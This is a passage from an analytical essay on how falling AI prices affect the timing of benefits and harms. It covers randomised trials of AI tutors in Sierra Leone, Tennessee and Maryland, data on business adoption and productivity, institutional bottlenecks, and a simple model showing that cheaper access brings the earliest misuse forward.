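Building resilience also takes time, which restrictions can provide. Export controls provide little time, since even halving Chinese companies' compute would add only about three months to their lag. The controls also do not slow the American companies that would probably build the first dangerous model. To gain years, governments would also have to limit what the leading companies train, before followers had a dangerous model to copy.

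## Cheap AI in schools and the wider economy

Limits on training also delay the good that better models could do. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses" made up of many AI systems smarter than leading experts. He predicted that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

Amodei is more cautious about speed in the essay than that prediction suggests. He rejects both the idea that such systems would transform the world almost at once and the idea that they would add very little. He compares intelligence to other things an economy needs, such as labour and land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and more intelligence may achieve little when something else is in short supply. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict,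 and laws and habits slow people down. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, but only gradually.

His argument is mainly about AI's ability, but its price matters too. The performance effect could bring the "geniuses" sooner, and the access effect could let a poor school use a model that only rich companies could afford a year or two earlier. Whether its pupils then learn more depends on what was holding them back.

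### Three trials of AI tutors

Price seems likely to matter in education. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that intensive tutoring by a person raises a struggling pupil's scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but often costs several thousand dollars. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. A language model can hold a tutoring conversation for almost nothing. In three large randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026, the learners paid nothing for the AI.

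| Trial | Learners | Role of the AI tutor | Actual use | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, late 2025 | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Teachers built lessons around it | about 15 hours per class | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 2024–26 | struggling pupils in 18 schools | One click away during maths practice | the median pupil used it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
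| Maryland, autumn 2025 | 2,379 university students | Optional, on the course website | 15% ever used it | −0.37 within the same courses |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Google and its partners randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use the company's Gemini model in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked on it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they learned. Google has an interest in a good result, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

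The average gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google estimates that pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who started equally far below gained about 0.06. Grade 8 classes gained about 0.35. Grade 7 classes did slightly worse than those without Gemini, although there were only 16 of them.

The price of AI was probably not the main obstacle in these schools. Pupils and Gemini exchanged about 113,000 messages. Even if each message used 5,000 tokens at $4 per million, the AI would have cost about $2,300, or less than $3 per pupil. The schools also needed tablets or computers, an internet connection and a day's training for each teacher. A field monitor at every school charged the devices and fixed faults. When Google asked teachers about difficulties, they most often mentioned the internet and electricity. These lessons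 only became practical once AI was cheap, but another tenfold fall in price would save only two or three dollars per pupil.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low randomly selected one or two grades in each school to spend their daily remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice programme. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints but withholds answers. Pupils in the other grades continued their usual remedial work. Nearly all the pupils who had Khanmigo tried it, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

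Scores rose, but each hour of practice helped about as much as other researchers had found for Khan Academy without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, prefers to emphasise a gain of 0.14, the estimate for pupils who took part for a full year. This is the same result, rescaled on the assumption that pupils who had left the remedial programme no longer benefited from it, and it includes the effect of ordinary practice.

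The licence cost about $15 per pupil a year, and making it free would not have led pupils to ask more questions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen pupil can already use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but most do not. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, but pupils in the remedial programme held about 2.6 chats a week that spring, the same as in the autumn. According to LA School Report, pupils were expected to use another AI tutoring programme for an hour a week, but used it for about two minutes in one school district and five in another.

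The University of Maryland's trial had the worst result and is the hardest to interpret. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) explains that Jing Liu and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors an AI study assistant for their courses. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those with access to the assistant had final grades 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

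Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If it lowered grades only by harming its users, each of them would have lost about 28 points, which is hard to believe. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since there were only 30 instructors and each may teach and mark differently. The assistant may also have changed how whole classes worked. Students with access used the course website less, and may have visited their instructors less often.

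Price did not limit the benefits in Maryland either, because students could use the assistant for free. The university had considered offering it to every instructor, but its provost, Jennifer King Rice, decided to test it first, which few institutions do. Low prices can also help ineffective tools spread, because institutions can easily give a cheap tool to everyone before anybody knows whether it works.

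### What a lower price can change

The average benefit from a tutor can be written as

gain = a × h × e,

where a is the share of learners who have access, h the hours they really use it, and e the gain per hour. A lower price mainly raises a. All three trials had already given access to everyone in the treatment group, so they show what remains to be solved once price is no longer a problem. In Sierra Leone, teachers made sure that h was high. In Tennessee and Maryland, h depended on whether learners chose to ask for help.

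An experiment in India tested the value of organisation more directly. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, studied 83 boarding schools that all had access to Khan Academy and found that stronger support for using it in lessons produced large learning gains. The experiment tested practice software, not AI tutors, but it supports the view that schools often need help using a tool more than they need a cheaper one.

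Pupils can learn less per hour with AI than without it. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which secondary-school pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it. A version that only guided pupils avoided this harm. At Harvard, 194 physics students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor built for particular lessons as they did in class, according to Playtech.

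Better models might raise both h and e, for example by speaking with pupils or remembering their past mistakes. The Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by autumn 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what the best AI tutors could do now. Learning is also an unusually hard case for AI because the learner has to make the effort. A company can ask AI to translate a contract and use the result, but a pupil who asks AI to do an exercise may learn nothing. Price could therefore matter more elsewhere in the economy.

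### Businesses and the American economy

Some businesses respond to price, as the popularity of cheap Chinese models on the OpenRouter marketplace shows. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports low use of open models elsewhere. In a March 2026 poll by Epoch AI, fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models. Fewer than 6% of the businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp used platforms associated with them.

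These numbers are compatible because OpenRouter counts tokens and Ramp counts businesses. Suppose 94 companies each use one million tokens a day from closed models, and six companies each use 20 million from open ones. Open models would then account for 6% of the companies and 56% of the tokens. OpenRouter attracts technically skilled customers who use a lot of AI and can switch models easily. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

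Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, think OpenRouter may still be an early sign of a wider shift. The poll came before Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the share of businesses using open models may have grown. Ramp's data could also miss companies that run open models on their own computers. But a shift to cheap models would not prove that the economy was benefiting sooner. A company that switches to a cheaper model for the same work saves money, while a company that starts using AI for the first time may change much more. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still used AI very little or not at all.

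If cheaper AI were already bringing large benefits, productivity (output per hour of work) should be growing faster. American productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The economist Joe Brusuelas similarly credited the 2025 gains to automation that companies bought during the pandemic, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026).

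Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom had added to American GDP by the third quarter of 2026 (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, which do not add to American output. The extra spending therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

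These estimates measure the effect of building data centres and owning AI shares. They leave out any gain from using AI, and Furman described the signs of such a gain as "debatable and not large". The estimates would be about the same if the data centres turned out to be useless, at least until investors realised it. Even an accurate GDP figure would miss some benefits, because GDP counts what people pay for and not how much a free chatbot helps them.

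The small effect so far is therefore weak evidence against Amodei's optimism. He was writing about systems more capable than any that businesses had used for long, and Carollo and colleagues also expect large productivity effects eventually. But the evidence counts against the simpler belief that benefits soon follow a fall in price. The price of GPT-4's level of ability has fallen a thousandfold, and economists are still debating whether they can see any effect on productivity.

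### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer an explanation for this delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. The essay develops ideas from *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute publication in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

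Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. If AI makes a share s of a process k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the total time falls from T₀ to

T = T₀[(1 − s) + s/k].

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. AI that makes discovery ten times as fast would reduce the total to 8.4 years. Making discovery a thousand times as fast would save less than five more months, while halving the time for trials and approval would save another four years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask how testing could become faster, for example through computer simulation and changes at regulators, rather than conclude that AI's benefits must wait.

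Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that factories once had a large central engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electricity made a better kind of factory possible, but cheaper electricity alone was not enough, because owners also had to be willing to redesign their buildings. Martin Baily, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that AI would also take a long time to affect productivity because "companies don't change that fast".

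One reply is that AI able to do a whole job would require much less reorganisation. A company has to change its routines to use a tool that does a third of an accountant's work, but an AI that did all of it could receive the same emails and meet the same deadlines as the accountant. If established companies were still too slow to adopt AI, new ones could start with AI workers and take their customers. Price would then matter a lot, because employers would compare the cost of running the AI with a salary.

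AI that can do research might also remove some of the bottlenecks. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need large, careful studies to detect any benefit. A drug with a dramatic effect would need a smaller trial. Better AI would then increase both s and k in the formula.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on abilities that AI has only begun to show. Even at Anthropic, AI still mostly assists human researchers. When Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A very capable system would still have to satisfy people who can refuse it. A hospital may not let an AI treat patients until a regulator approves it, and a court has to decide who pays when the AI makes a mistake.

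The reply works best where one organisation controls the whole process. AI research is a good example, because a company can test a new model on its own work the day it is ready, without asking a regulator or customer. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. In the same month, Furman could barely see AI's effect on productivity in the wider economy. If this pattern continues, AI's abilities could move further ahead of its benefits, and falling prices would do little to close the gap.

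### Whether harms face the same delays

Many benefits of cheap AI require wide use, but a single person who is willing and able can cause some harms without waiting for a school board, regulator or hospital to adopt it.

A simple model shows why price may affect the two differently. Suppose N people or organisations have access to a new ability, and each waits a random time before using it, with an average of m years. If the waits are independent and follow an exponential distribution, half of the N have started after

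m ln 2 years,

but the first one starts, on average, after only

m/N years.

With an average wait of five years and N at 1,000, half of users start within about three and a half years, but the first starts within two days. If a lower price increases N to 10,000, the first starts in under five hours, while the others take as long as before. The lower price therefore brings forward a harm that depends on the fastest user, but not a benefit that depends on typical users.

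Real attackers are slower than this because they need a target, some skill and often money. Those building a biological weapon also need a laboratory. Harms that depend on large organisations, such as mass surveillance or replacing many workers at once, would face many of the same delays as benefits.

Some benefits also avoid the delays. Someone with a medical question can ask a chatbot tonight, and a volunteer who maintains a program can use a cheap model to look for flaws. So cheaper AI brings forward uses that one person can carry out alone more than uses that need many people to cooperate, and this difference matters more than whether a use is good or bad. Unfortunately, the most serious misuse of open-weight models would be something one person could do alone, while better schools and new medicines mostly need many people to cooperate.

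Amodei shares some of this concern. He wrote in a later essay that it was "deeply unclear" whether society's institutions were mature enough to handle the power AI would soon give them (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put much more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence.

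Like other benefits, resilience can be slow to arrive because it usually requires organisations to change. A school that takes five years to learn how to use an AI tutor loses some of the benefit. The same delay in replacing a hospital's vulnerable computers leaves it exposed throughout to a growing number of people who can afford to attack it.
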